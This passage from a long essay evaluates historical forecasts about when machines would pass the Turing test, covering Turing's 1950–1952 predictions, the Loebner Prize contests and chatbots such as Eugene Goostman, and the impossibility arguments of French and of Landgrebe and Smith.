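ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came close to the 30% in Turing's forecast with some judges. In the three-party test, it won 20 of its 73 games with online workers, or 27%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true win rates that fit this result reasonably well, runs from about 17% to 38%, so ELIZA's true rate with such judges could be above 30%. If it is, ELIZA fulfilled Turing's forecast more than thirty years early.

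ELIZA did worse with students, in the longer games and in the two-party tests. But in the two-party tests of 2023 and 2024, judges also mistook about a third of the real people for machines. Their overall accuracy with ELIZA therefore comes to about 72% in both years, again within three points of Turing's 70%.

These judges may have been easy for ELIZA to fool, since people who know modern chatbots could take its clumsy replies as a sign that they aren't talking to one. The Dartmouth judges were much harder to fool. Copeland thinks judges in such contests are so determined not to be fooled by a program that they end up mistaking people for machines. Turing's average interrogator probably has more in common with the online workers, who had no special interest in the subject. A test with ordinary people in 2000 could conceivably have found a program that reached 30%, in which case Turing's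 forecast came true but nobody noticed.

### The forecasts of 1951 and 1952

*A Transcript of Turing's Lecture* (Turing, 1951) records "Can Digital Computers Think?", a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. Turing gave the same date as in his 1950 forecast but set a higher standard. He thought it probable that by the end of the century people could program a machine so that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or the machine was answering. The test would be something like an oral examination, but with the questions and answers typed.

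That sounds much closer to 50% than to 30%, and an oral examination is a searching conversation. This is also the only one of the three forecasts for which Turing gave anything like a probability. If "probable" means more than 50%, and no machine met the standard by 2000, his Brier score is above 0.25, worse than if he had said 50%.

Eight months later Turing returned to the BBC for a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Newman said he would like to be there for the match between man and machine, but supposed it would be a long time before the machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing answered, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

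No recording exists, so the quotation depends on scripts. The King's College archive in Cambridge has two copies of an undated typescript of *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* and lists broadcasts on 14 and 23 January 1952. Copeland printed the text from a BBC script with a note that the Talks Department had not checked it against the version "as broadcast". Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum that all four speakers changed the original script before going on air, and that Turing changed the most. The versions seem to differ, since Proudfoot quotes Turing as saying that an analogy can "ring the bell" in the brain, a phrase missing from Copeland's text. But she also gives "at least 100 years" as what he said on the radio, so that line was very probably broadcast as printed. The speakers were reading prepared remarks, so the answer was more deliberate than it sounds.

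Copeland thinks Turing's 1952 forecast was about a more substantial success than his 1950 forecast. He takes Turing to mean that, with no questions barred, no machine would fool a jury as often as a man posing as a woman does until at least 2052. The two forecasts would then be consistent, because a machine could win 30% of its five-minute games in 2000 and still need another half century to match a person in an unrestricted test.

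The exact wording fits less well. Newman asked when the machine would stand *any* chance, and a machine that wins 30% of its games has a chance. Turing had not barred any questions in 1950 either. The main remaining difference is the five-minute limit in the 1950 forecast. Newman wanted to make up some of the questions himself, and he knew the Manchester machine well, but Turing had just said that the jury should not be expert about machines.

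The 1951 lecture is harder to reconcile with the 1952 discussion, because the two seem to forecast nearly the same feat but for dates at least fifty years apart. Turing may have become more cautious. He said in the discussion that he had tried to teach a machine a simple operation and that it had learned very slowly. He also said that "all the real technical difficulty" lay in how long a machine would take, whereas in 1950 he had thought that machines were probably fast enough. His view of memory had hardly changed. He equated one digit of storage with one nerve cell, and Jefferson put the number of cells at 10 to 15 billion, close to the low estimate that Turing had favoured in 1950.

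Turing may also have adjusted what he said to suit his audience. Goncalves (2020) argues that his various versions of the test came out of a scientific controversy with Jefferson, the physicist Douglas Hartree and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Jefferson was still critical in 1952, complaining that Turing spoke with great confidence and recalling that people since Descartes had been promising an artificial man within a few years. A BBC producer who met Turing in 1950 suspected that a bad reception for his paper was making him "excessively cautious". But Turing gave the confident lecture after that meeting, which fits poorly with the producer's explanation.

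Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing predicted a machine would pass his test around 2000. This fairly corrects people who cite the 1950 paper, where he predicted something easier. But "myth" is too strong, because in 1951 he came very close to predicting a pass by the end of the century.

The 1952 forecast gives only an earliest date, 2052, so any earlier success refutes it. Jones and Bergen's judges could ask whatever they liked, and GPT-4.5 passed their test 27 years before that date. The forecast could be defended on the grounds that "no questions barred" also implies no time limit, and GPT-4-Turbo did fail Temtsin and colleagues' test, which had no time limit. But ChatGPT 5.2 roughly broke even in the Finnish test, which also had no time limit. That defence therefore already looks shaky, though the Finnish test was too small to settle the matter. With ordinary judges and short chats,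 machines first passed about halfway between Turing's dates of 2000 and 2052.

### Whether one can say that machines think

In the same paragraph of the 1950 paper, Turing also wrote that he believed "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much by the end of the century that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to disagree. A poll would be a good way to settle this forecast, since it concerns what people say and believe. Turing had begun the paper by dismissing as absurd the idea of using a Gallup poll to answer a different question, whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

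In Turing's day, anyone who spoke of machines thinking could expect an argument. Jefferson had said in 1949 that if people said "wireless valves think, we may despair of language". Braithwaite opened the 1952 discussion by conceding that the question might seem too absurd to discuss. The BBC estimated that about 100,000 people heard the first broadcast. Some of them replied that thinking was "the God-given prerogative of man", or that a computer would never be more than a cleverly constructed mass of metal. Of the listeners the BBC polled, 54% gave the programme an A or A+, but they were rating how much they liked it, not whether they agreed with Turing. Yet newspapers were writing about "electronic brains", so people already used mental words loosely for computers.

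Turing was largely right about the use of words, if not about the date. AI companies now sell models with a "thinking" mode, and people rarely object when someone says that a chatbot is still thinking. He was wrong about educated opinion. Marcus, for one, denies that the recent test results show intelligence. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a Cambridge centre for AI research, summarises an article in *Science* that proposes asking whether a system suits a particular role, whether it helps the people who work with it, and whether its use is good for society, instead of whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. These examples don't show what most educated people believe, but anyone who says in 2026 that machines literally think should still expect to be contradicted.

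## The Loebner Prize and other public contests

Turing's forecast was for the end of the century, but an annual contest, the Loebner Prize, began testing machines in 1991. Hugh Loebner, whose company made theatre and crowd-control equipment, sponsored the contest, which ran 29 times through 2019. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) describes it as the best known of several such competitions and notes that nobody had yet won the main prize. For most of the contest's run, its latest result was the obvious place to check how close machines were to passing as human.

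### The awards and the rules

Loebner says in *Why a Loebner Prize* that he had hoped to write an AI program in the early 1980s, but realised that even if it could pass a Turing test, he would have nowhere to prove it. He launched the prize in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts, on condition that it hold a contest every year and always pick a winner.

Each year, the creator of the program that judges found most human received a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, even if the program was poor. Loebner also offered two one-time awards, neither of which was won. The silver, worth $25,000, was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation, and forecasting sites later based questions on it. The gold, worth $100,000, required the program to handle sound and pictures as well, and awarding it would have ended the contest.

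The $100,000 prize was originally easier to win. Hutchens (1997) reports in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* that the early rules offered it to any program whose median rank from the judges beat that of at least one human. In a 2001 email, *Re: Turing Test question*, Loebner recalled that he first wanted to include robotics, and that he added sound and pictures to the requirements after the whole prize committee resigned. Hutchens, who won the bronze in 1996, complained that the change removed the main reason to enter.

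The format changed so often that results from different years are hard to compare. The figures for 2003 to 2008 come from *2008 Loebner Prize* (Shah, 2009). Shah helped organise some of the contests.

| Contest | Judges per program | Time | Partners | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 10 | About 7 minutes each | One at a time | Fixed |
| 2003 | 9 | 5 minutes each | One at a time | Free |
| 2004–2007 | 4 | Over 20 minutes per pair | Program and human together | Free |
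| 2008 | 12 | 5 minutes per pair | Program and human together | Free |
| 2013–2015 | 4 | 25 minutes per pair | Program and human together | Free |
| 2019 | Visitors to an exhibition | Open sessions over four days | Programs only | Free |

### PC Therapist in 1991

The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber was a referee at the first contest, in Boston. As Shieber (1994) recounts in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the committee knew that no program could pass as human in an open conversation, so it limited each hidden partner to a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". It used a newspaper advertisement to recruit ten judges with no special knowledge of computers. The plan was for six programs and four people, but equipment failures reduced the number of people to two. The organisers also cut the conversations from about fifteen minutes to about seven to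 meet press deadlines.

Each judge ranked all eight partners from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist won, with five of the ten judges placing it on the human side of the line. The other five programs fooled judges three times in total, so programs passed as human in 8 of 60 judgments, or 13%. By Shieber's count, three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a machine, at least one of them because she knew too much.

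PC Therapist's 50% success rate appeared to beat Turing's 30% mark nine years early. The scoring caused some of the judges' errors. Judges knew that at least two of their partners were people, and exactly two were, so a judge who took a person for a machine also had to call a machine human. Robert Epstein, the contest's director, replied that this could have forced only two of the errors. If so, at least three of the ten judges took PC Therapist for a person without being forced to.

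The restrictions on what judges could say are a better reason to disregard the result. Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so his program was on topic even when it talked nonsense. When Shieber asked him how he would expose the program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it later repeated it, then asking the same question several times. Both methods broke the rules. Weintraub later advertised the program as the first to pass the Turing test, until the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, threatened to sue.

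Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy. The organisers dropped the topic limit in 1995, and Hutchens reports that the programs then did considerably worse. But all the judges that year worked in the computer industry, so their expertise may have mattered as much as the freedom to ask anything.

### Shieber, Minsky and Loebner

Shieber thought the contest was premature. He compared it with the Kremer prize, which offered £5,000 in 1959 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a half-mile figure of eight. A team won it in 1977. He argued that the prize worked because the basic science already existed and only the engineering remained.

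The science needed for machine conversation did not yet exist, and Shieber illustrated the problem by imagining an annual flying contest that begins in 1492. The first winner has springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everyone builds bigger springs for the next contest. After twenty-five years the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress in flight, much as Epstein had just said about machine conversation since ELIZA. During those years other people have been studying anatomy and birds, but the contest results don't reflect their work. Shieber wanted Loebner to reward important discoveries instead, whenever a committee of experts found one that deserved it.

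Loebner replied that a guaranteed annual prize gave entrants time for long-term work. He added that research on springs would also have been useful, citing Mozart's complaint that the mail coach to Vienna had badly hurt his backside. He also expected the contest to measure the state of the art as it advanced.

His point about long-term work is weak. A few thousand dollars a year can't pay for much research, and an entrant who spends ten years on a fundamental advance will lose to simple tricks every year until it works. Hutchens's win was a rough test of this. In February 1996 he gave himself one month to write a program that could beat Weintraub's, which had taken five years, because he wanted to show that the contest was futile.

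The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called the prize an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offered $100 to anyone who could stop it. Loebner replied jokingly that a grand-prize winner would end the contest and Minsky would then owe that person $100, which made Minsky a co-sponsor. This did not answer the complaint about publicity. The contest did attract attention. The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992) told members that computers had "made history", and by the time Zimmer (1992) interviewed Weintraub for *Discover*, reporters and film crews were taking up much of Weintraub's time.

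### Elbot in 2008

The highest mark out of 100 that any judge gave a program fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006, which *Emotion in the Turing Test* (Shah and Warwick, 2009) described as a downward trend. Shah blamed the change in 2004 from short single chats to long paired ones. That could explain why programs did worse than in 2003, but not why they did worse in 2006 than in 2004, since the pairing and the length stayed the same. There were four judges each year, so the top mark depended heavily on how generous one of them was.

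Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, organised the 2008 contest there with Shah. More than a hundred people tried thirteen programs in a preliminary round. Scott Jensen, one of the screeners, told each program that his car was red and asked what colour it was. Only two or three answered correctly, and just one, Eugene Goostman, could still answer when he asked again in his next message.

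In the 2008 final, twelve judges had five minutes with each pair of partners. Shah (2009) reports in *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence* that Elbot, by Fred Roberts, deceived three judges (25%). One more would have taken it past 30%, but with so few judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%. In one of the three successes, Elbot was paired with a woman who wasn't a native English speaker, and the judge took her for the machine. Eugene's only success was also against her.

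Turilli and Floridi (2008), who judged the final and wrote about it with fellow judge Mariarosaria Taddeo, found that one or two questions were usually enough to tell the program from the person. Floridi asked, "if we shake hands, whose hand am I holding?" The human objected that the conversation shouldn't mention bodily contact, and the program replied that we live in eternity. Turilli and Floridi thought other judges wasted time on questions such as "are you a computer?", which a person and a program can answer equally well.

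Elbot's character was a sarcastic robot that, according to io9's *Loebner Winner Doesn't Believe Turing Test is Proof of AI*, pointed out that it was a machine while trying to pass as human. This could help it pass, because people joke about being robots and nobody expects a program to do so. Jones and Bergen noticed a similar effect with ELIZA, which some of their judges took for human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

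### Eugene Goostman

The programmers Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen began developing the chatbot Eugene Goostman in Saint Petersburg in 2001. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa in Ukraine, with a guinea pig and a father who was a gynaecologist. Veselov chose the age because a boy that old knows some things but nobody expects him to know everything. Judges could also attribute his odd grammar to his being foreign.

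On 23 June 2012, the hundredth anniversary of Turing's birth, Warwick, Shah and their colleagues ran a contest at Bletchley Park with 30 judges, five programs and 25 human foils. They announced that Eugene had convinced 29% of the judges. No whole number of judges out of 30 gives 29%, so they must have counted conversations. Seven out of 24 would fit, because each program would have had 24 paired conversations if the organisers divided them equally. In half of those, Eugene would have been paired with another program instead of a person.

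Shah, Warwick and colleagues report combined results for all five programs in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*. Judges took a program for human in 5 of 30 single conversations and in 8 of 60 paired ones, where the other partner was a person. In four of those eight, the judge thought both partners were human. The 13% rate in the paired format is lower than ELIZA's 23% with Jones and Bergen's judges, who had to choose which of the two partners was human.

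Two of the 2012 transcripts are recognisably Eugene's. When asked about musical instruments, it said it was tone-deaf but that its guinea pig squealed Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" every morning. When asked whether it wore a dress or trousers to work, it said it was too young to make money. It also kept asking judges about their jobs and where they came from. In the second conversation, the judge sent six messages to Eugene and only four to the human, who gave short and rather dull answers. The persona therefore took up judges' time as well as excusing mistakes.

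The second contest took place at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014, sixty years after Turing's death. It again had 30 judges, five programs and 25 humans. Ten judges, or 33%, took Eugene for human. The organisers claimed the next day, in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), that Eugene was the first program to pass the Turing test. Warwick argued that earlier claims didn't count because a true Turing test does not fix the topics in advance, and he said this one had been independently verified. Phys.org's version, *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), called Eugene a "supercomputer", while the university's archived copy uses "computer programme".

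Critics objected at once. Murray Shanahan, a professor of AI at Imperial College London, rejected the claim (Imperial College London, *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*). The NESS (2014), a sceptics' site, argued that the persona made the test easier by excusing both ignorance and bad English. Others pointed out that a version of the chatbot Cleverbot had won 59% of 1,334 votes at an Indian festival in 2011. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Eugene how many legs a camel has, it answered between two and four.

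Another weakness is the test's small size. Eugene fooled ten of 30 judges, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 53%, and any of the five programs could have had a lucky result. If each program had a true rate of 20%, at least one would fool ten or more judges in about 27% of such contests. But luck is unlikely to fully explain the result, because Eugene had scored 29% two years earlier with the same organisers. Its true rate was probably near 30% with the kind of judges they recruited.

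Eugene may well have met the standard in Turing's 1950 forecast, fourteen years late. The organisers were wrong to call this a pass, since Turing never set 30% as the criterion for passing and judges still identified the program correctly most of the time. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) discusses the separate question of whether a pass would mean that machines had human-like intelligence.

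### Forecasts from people around the contests

The organisers of the 1991 contest told *The Guardian* they were confident that a system would pass within 10 to 20 years, or by 2011 at the latest. Ordinary judges could still tell the best machine from a person in five-minute paired chats until 2025. If "confident" meant 90%, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. Few of the other forecasts are precise enough to score.

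| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisers | 1991 | A pass within 10 to 20 years | Wrong by 14 years at the late end of the range |
| Dennett | By 1994 | The contest would teach little about AI for a long time, but something about social psychology | Right |
| Shieber | 1994 | A pass at an unpredictable time, and not for a long while | Right, but with no date |
| Loebner | By 1994 | Somebody would one day win the $100,000 | Wrong, since the contest ended first |
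| Hutchens | 1996 | Nobody would write a program that could pass because of the contest | Right |
| Warwick | 2008 | A pass at Reading that year was "a real possibility" | It didn't happen |
| Shah | 2008 | It wouldn't be long before a program met Turing's 30% mark | Six years if Eugene counts, fifteen if not |
| Shah | 2008 | Eugene would win the Loebner Prize one year | Wrong |

Warwick also said that machines were "getting extremely close". If his "real possibility" meant 20%, his Brier score is a respectable 0.04, and if it meant 50%, it is 0.25. His forecast generated a lot of excitement at little risk to him, and a reader in 2008 couldn't have known which probability he meant.

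The critics did better, but mostly in predicting what would become of the contest. Shieber and Hutchens both expected progress to come from elsewhere, but neither said when. Turilli and Floridi wrote that after half a century of "more or less zero progress", people should seriously reconsider whether true AI was feasible, and they suspected that truly intelligent machines might never exist. They also held that passing the test required understanding. The results from 2025 count against this view unless GPT-4.5 understands what it says, although they could reply that they had never trusted untrained judges.

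### What the contests were worth as a signal

A straight line from Elbot's 25% in 2008 to Eugene's 33% in 2014 reaches 50% in 2026, a year after GPT-4.5 passed that mark. This extrapolation would have been more accurate than most forecasts by people around the contests, but only by luck. Elbot's score came from 12 judges and Eugene's from 30, too few to distinguish the slope from no improvement. Both programs were also scripts, and no script reached 50% in an open paired test.

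Small panels made any progress hard to detect. With four judges, a program can score only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A program that fools judges 20% of the time will fool nobody in 41% of such contests, while one that fools them 5% of the time will fool at least one judge in 19%. A forecaster would need many years of results under the same rules to tell these two programs apart, but the rules rarely stayed the same for more than a few years.

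Most entrants were hobbyists and small businesses. Shah pointed out that they received no money from the research councils, and blamed academics who called the programs poor but did nothing to improve them. Salon (2003) quoted one explanation for why academics stayed away, which was that researchers like Minsky wanted machines that understood and had little respect for mimicry. Shieber thought that trying to win took time away from research. People who had commercial reasons to fool strangers also stayed away. A reader of *New Scientist* commented in 2008 that better chatbots already existed, and that their makers were using them to trick people into clicking on malicious links.

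Entrants wrote scripted replies because programs that used them won. Hutchens's winning program, HeX, looked for keywords in each sentence and picked one of his ready-made replies. If it found none, it checked for common tricks, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered them with jokes. It could also fall back on hundreds of templates that turned the judge's sentence into a non sequitur. Hutchens had studied the transcripts of earlier contests and found that repetition most often exposed the programs, so HeX never used the same reply twice.

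Hutchens entered a second program, MegaHAL, as a joke. It learned from a body of text which words tend to follow each pair of words, then chose its own words according to those probabilities. GPT-4.5 also produces text by choosing likely next words, but it takes account of far more of the conversation and learned from far more text. MegaHAL talked mostly nonsense, and Hutchens was sure it would come last. The 1996 contest therefore included a tiny program of the same kind as those that would eventually pass, and a forecaster who went by the judges' rankings would have dismissed it. This closely resembles Shieber's story about springs.

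From 2013 to 2019 only two programs won, Bruce Wilcox's Rose and Steve Worswick's Mitsuku. The 2018 contest was the last in which judges compared the programs with humans. In 2019 members of the public chatted with seventeen programs that they knew to be programs, and there has been no contest since. Five years after the 2018 contest, GPT-4 came within a point of 50% in Jones and Bergen's two-party test. Had the contest continued, somebody would probably have entered a language model and the scores would have jumped, but the contest would still have recorded the change only as it happened.

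The contests showed early on that a persona could give judges a reason to forgive a program's bad answers. In 1991, PC Therapist was whimsical and another program posed as a seven-year-old. *Human-Computer Conversation* mentions a program that narrowly missed winning in 1997 as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, had mocked this approach in 1974 by offering a typewriter connected to nothing as a perfect simulation of a patient who never responds.

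A persona didn't always work. Thomas Whalen, who had won in 1994, made his 1995 program a barely literate night cleaner in trouble over a stolen radio, hoping that judges would ask about the radio. They preferred to raise their own subjects, and he came second to Weintraub. A script has answers only for the topics its author thought of, while a language model can improvise the rest of the character.

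Eugene's persona excused how little the program knew. Language models such as GPT-4.5 also need a persona, because they can easily seem to know too much. In 1991, a judge mistook Cynthia Clay for a machine because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

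## Arguments from principle that machines would not pass

Some forecasters argued that the nature of human thought or language would prevent machines from passing. They named no year and did not rely on trends. One success under the right conditions would refute such a forecast, but no number of failures could prove it. The cognitive scientist Robert French published one of these arguments in 1990, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have defended another since 2019. Both arguments involve three claims that are easy to confuse: that no machine will pass a short test with ordinary judges, that none will pass an unlimited test with experts, and that passing requires human experience.

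### French's subcognitive questions

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but not that anyone would build one in the near future, because he thought the test demanded too much. He imagined islanders who have only ever seen seagulls fly, and who certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters would fail this test, and he thought the Turing test would likewise reject any intelligence that wasn't human.

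French called a question subcognitive if it reveals the unconscious associations between a person's concepts. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster after reading "bread" than after reading "dog". An interrogator could time a group of people on such pairs the day before the test, give both players the same task, and pick as the human the player whose times were closer to the group's averages.

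He expected critics to call this unfair, since reaction times seem to have little to do with intelligence. So he proposed games in which the players rate things from 0 to 10:

- "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, a computer company, or air-filled bags for walking on water
- "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear, an accountant in a W.C. Fields film, or a glamorous film star
- dry leaves as hiding places, radios as musical instruments, or grand pianos as wheelbarrows

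A machine can't look up the invented name "Flugly", which French thought suited a teddy bear because it calls to mind "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling. No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide in piles of them, but he guessed that people would rate dry leaves as hiding places at about 4.

His argument has five steps:

1. A lifetime in a human body and a particular culture gives a person's concepts associations of varying strength.
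2. People from the same culture share enough of these associations for the interrogator to poll some of them in advance and use their average answers.
3. No theory predicts the strengths, and there are far too many for programmers to enter by hand.
4. A machine that hasn't lived a human life will therefore stray further from the averages than a real person does.
5. Organisers can't ban such questions, because ordinary ones rely on the same associations. Even Turing's interrogator asked about the wording of a sonnet.

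Step 4 is weaker than it looks, because people disagree with each other too. Suppose that individual ratings scatter around the average with a standard deviation of σ, and that the machine's rating on question *i* is off by *bᵢ*. Over *n* questions, a real person's squared distances from the averages will add up to about *n*σ², and the machine's to the sum of *bᵢ*². The machine looks more human whenever

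average of *bᵢ*² < σ²

If people typically differ from the average answer by 2 points and the machine by 1, then over 50 questions the squared differences add up to about 200 for the person and 50 for the machine. French's interrogator would therefore pick the machine as the human. The machine can pass this test without a human's exact associations, as long as its errors are smaller than the ordinary disagreement between people. An interrogator could reject players who are suspiciously close to the average, but a machine could then add random variation to its answers.

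### Associations learned from text

In step 3, French considered programmers who enter associations by hand or copy them from polls, but not a program that learns them by reading. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried something close to this with the search engine AltaVista, which covered about 350 million web pages in English. He took questions from French's later work and measured how often the relevant words appeared near each other on those pages.

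For the teddy bear, he counted pages that contained "teddy" and had "bear" within ten words of a word beginning with "Flu", then divided that count by the number of pages with both "teddy" and "bear". He scaled the results so that the lowest in each group got 1 and the highest got 10.

| Question | Matching pages | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Flugly as a glamorous actress | 1 of 12,216 | 1 |
| Flugly as an accountant in a film | 4 of 21,682 | 2 |
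| Flugly as a teddy bear | 421 of 508,833 | 10 |
| Banana peels as musical instruments | 1 of 2,998 | 1 |
| Radios as musical instruments | 1,253 of 1,006,207 | 4 |
| Coconut shells as musical instruments | 5 of 1,880 | 10 |

In 1990 French had suggested a rating of 3 or 4 for radios, and Turney reports that French seemed to agree that the answers were human-like. But the evidence is weak. The scaling guarantees a 1 and a 10 in each group, so only the order and the middle rating could be wrong, and chance alone would get both orders right once in 36 tries. The one match for the actress was a page about milk advertising that contained the word "Fluid". Turney also wrote the search queries himself, though he allowed only one try at each, and he checked the ratings only with an informal survey.

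French had argued that a machine without a human life could not answer questions that depend on associations people form by living one. Turney needed only to make it plausible that a machine could, and he showed that people's writing preserves some of these associations. Language models learn from far more text, and they don't need a researcher to turn each question into a search.

French later came to accept part of this. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, an essay published in *Science* in April 2012, he described a home whose cameras and microphones had recorded 85% of a child's waking life from birth to age three. He asked whether it was so far-fetched that a machine with a complete record of a person's experience could build a network of associations similar to that person's and pass the test. He told the journalist Charles Q. Choi that passing would be hard, "but I think it's possible."

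By December, French sounded much less open to the idea of a machine passing. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (French, 2012), he was "convinced no machine will pass a Turing Test" in the foreseeable future. His example was that if you press your palms together with the middle fingers folded down, you can't separate your ring fingers. A machine might find that fact on the web, but he thought there were thousands of other quirks of the body and mind to ask about. His two statements are compatible if he meant that a pass was possible but distant, though a reader looking for a forecast in 2012 could have drawn either conclusion.

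The ring-finger question also has a practical weakness, which French noticed in April. Once somebody publishes the answer, a machine can learn it, so an interrogator has to keep inventing new questions of this kind.

### Invented words and language models

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives French's rating games to a modern language model and compares its answers with those of a polled group. The closest experiments come from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language.

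*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested ChatGPT and a smaller model, Vicuna, in 12 experiments each. It presented every item 1,000 times, enough to measure how much a model's answers vary as well as their average. *HLB* (2024) describes ten experiments for comparing models with people. One tests whether models, like people, match spiky-sounding words such as "takete" with spiky objects and round-sounding words such as "maluma" with round objects. This resembles the Flugly question, but the classic examples are well known, so a model may have read about them.

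*The Two Word Test* (2023) is closer to French's category game. It uses ratings from 150 people, on a scale of 0 to 4, of how much sense pairs of nouns make. The researchers dropped 392 pairs that averaged between 1.5 and 2.5 because people found them ambiguous, which left 761 meaningful pairs and 977 nonsensical ones. Dropping them makes the test cleaner, but French's questions depend on doubtful cases. His 4 out of 10 for dry leaves would be 1.6 on this scale, within the range the researchers excluded.

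*Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) bears on French's argument. Models invented words for fictional languages, and then people and two models guessed what the words meant. The models were right more often than the people. Both models recognised "gron" as "he was", for example, though both missed "luliya", which meant "contact". The researchers suggest that the models used some clues similar to people's and others that people could not use. Because models had also invented the words, part of the guessing models' advantage may come from tendencies that models share.

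French expected a machine to fail because it lacked human associations. His forecast could come true for a different reason. His interrogator looks for typical answers rather than correct ones, so these models might fail by picking up on more than a typical person would.

### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

In *There is no general AI* (2019), Landgrebe, founder of the German AI company Cognotekt, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argued that no computer can pass the Turing test because nobody can model human dialogue mathematically. They reasoned that a computer can only run a program, and that a program that held real conversations would have to implement such a model. They concluded that there can be no general AI, by which they meant a machine with the full range of human cognitive ability.

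Landgrebe and Smith gave two reasons for thinking the model can't exist. The first is that no collection of examples could ever be large enough. A machine learns from examples of inputs and outputs, and it handles new inputs only if they are similar enough to the old ones. But speakers vary their topic, tone, wording and intentions, and each remark changes the context for the next. The second reason is that dialogue doesn't meet the mathematical requirements of any known type of model.

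They also argued that a machine has no intentions or life history, so it needs a cover story, as a spy does. There is a fact about every detail of a real life, even if the person has forgotten it, but a cover story always has gaps, which a machine under questioning would have to fill by making something up. They compared this to the way dementia patients invent memories.

They considered Turing's version of the test too weak and called his five-minute criterion a "hack". Their "strong" test would last four to six hours, which they give as the typical length of an interrogation session by the Stasi, the East German secret police. It would be spoken, either side could take the initiative, and the machine would be able to see the interrogator. (They also misread Turing's 70% as the rate at which a machine must fool interrogators, though GPT-4.5 cleared even that.)

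But their forecast covered short conversations as well as the strong test. They wrote that most people would "rapidly sense" that something was wrong with a machine, and that the flaws of XiaoIce, a popular Microsoft chatbot, would make anyone realise "immediately" that it wasn't human. Experiments since 2023 contradict these claims as forecasts about machines in general.

Landgrebe and Smith discussed GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-4, and noted that it answered only 4.1% of questions correctly in one test. They dismissed as "magical thinking" the idea that proper use of language would emerge with enough storage and computing power. OpenAI released GPT-4 within four years of their paper, and it proved them wrong by fooling judges about half the time.

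To pass as human, a machine only has to avoid mistakes that the judge will notice. The argument wrongly assumed that it has to master dialogue. The variety of human conversation can even help the machine, because a question that people might answer in many ways gives it many replies that would sound human. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a critique of Landgrebe and Smith's later book, Rapaport similarly argues that they show at most that a perfect model is out of reach with current mathematics, and that a machine may not need a perfect one.

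When the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* appeared in 2022, the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) summed up their view of whether AI would surpass human intelligence as "not by 2025, not ever!" Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) came out after language models had begun to pass short tests. Its publisher describes the core argument as unchanged, and another description of the book presents the argument as applying to language models such as ChatGPT.

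The book's main claim, however, is that no AI can equal or exceed human intelligence. This is harder to refute with a conversation than the claim in the 2019 paper's subtitle, *Why Turing machines cannot pass the Turing test*. They had already said in 2019 that fooling an interrogator in writing would not demonstrate general AI, so they didn't invent that defence after machines succeeded.

### Refuting the forecast and refuting the argument

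| Claim | French | Landgrebe and Smith |
|---|---|---|
| No machine will pass a short test with ordinary judges | Refuted, if he meant this when he rejected Turing's prediction | Refuted for typed chats |
| No machine will pass an unlimited test with experts | Untested | Untested in the form they proposed |
| Passing requires human experience | Refuted for short tests, open for expert ones | Refuted for short tests, open for expert ones |

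French's argument did not imply that machines would fail with ordinary judges, so the machines' success with such judges does not refute it. His interrogator polls people beforehand and compares 50 to 100 answers, and French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, limited the claim to a "rigorously administered" test. Such a test might fit into five minutes if the interrogator pasted in 50 questions, since each player would have six seconds for each rating. The judges in the experiments lacked this preparation, so their mistakes are weak evidence about whether his questions would work. Turney's reply weakened the argument more than these results did, and it came 24 years before GPT-4.5's success.

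Landgrebe and Smith's argument is more vulnerable to the test results. If no program can cope with the variety of open conversation, ordinary people should notice within minutes, as Landgrebe and Smith expected. They could still argue instead that small errors build up and only become noticeable in a long interrogation. Llama's lower win rate in the fifteen-minute games fits that view, but judges were still far from detecting Llama reliably.

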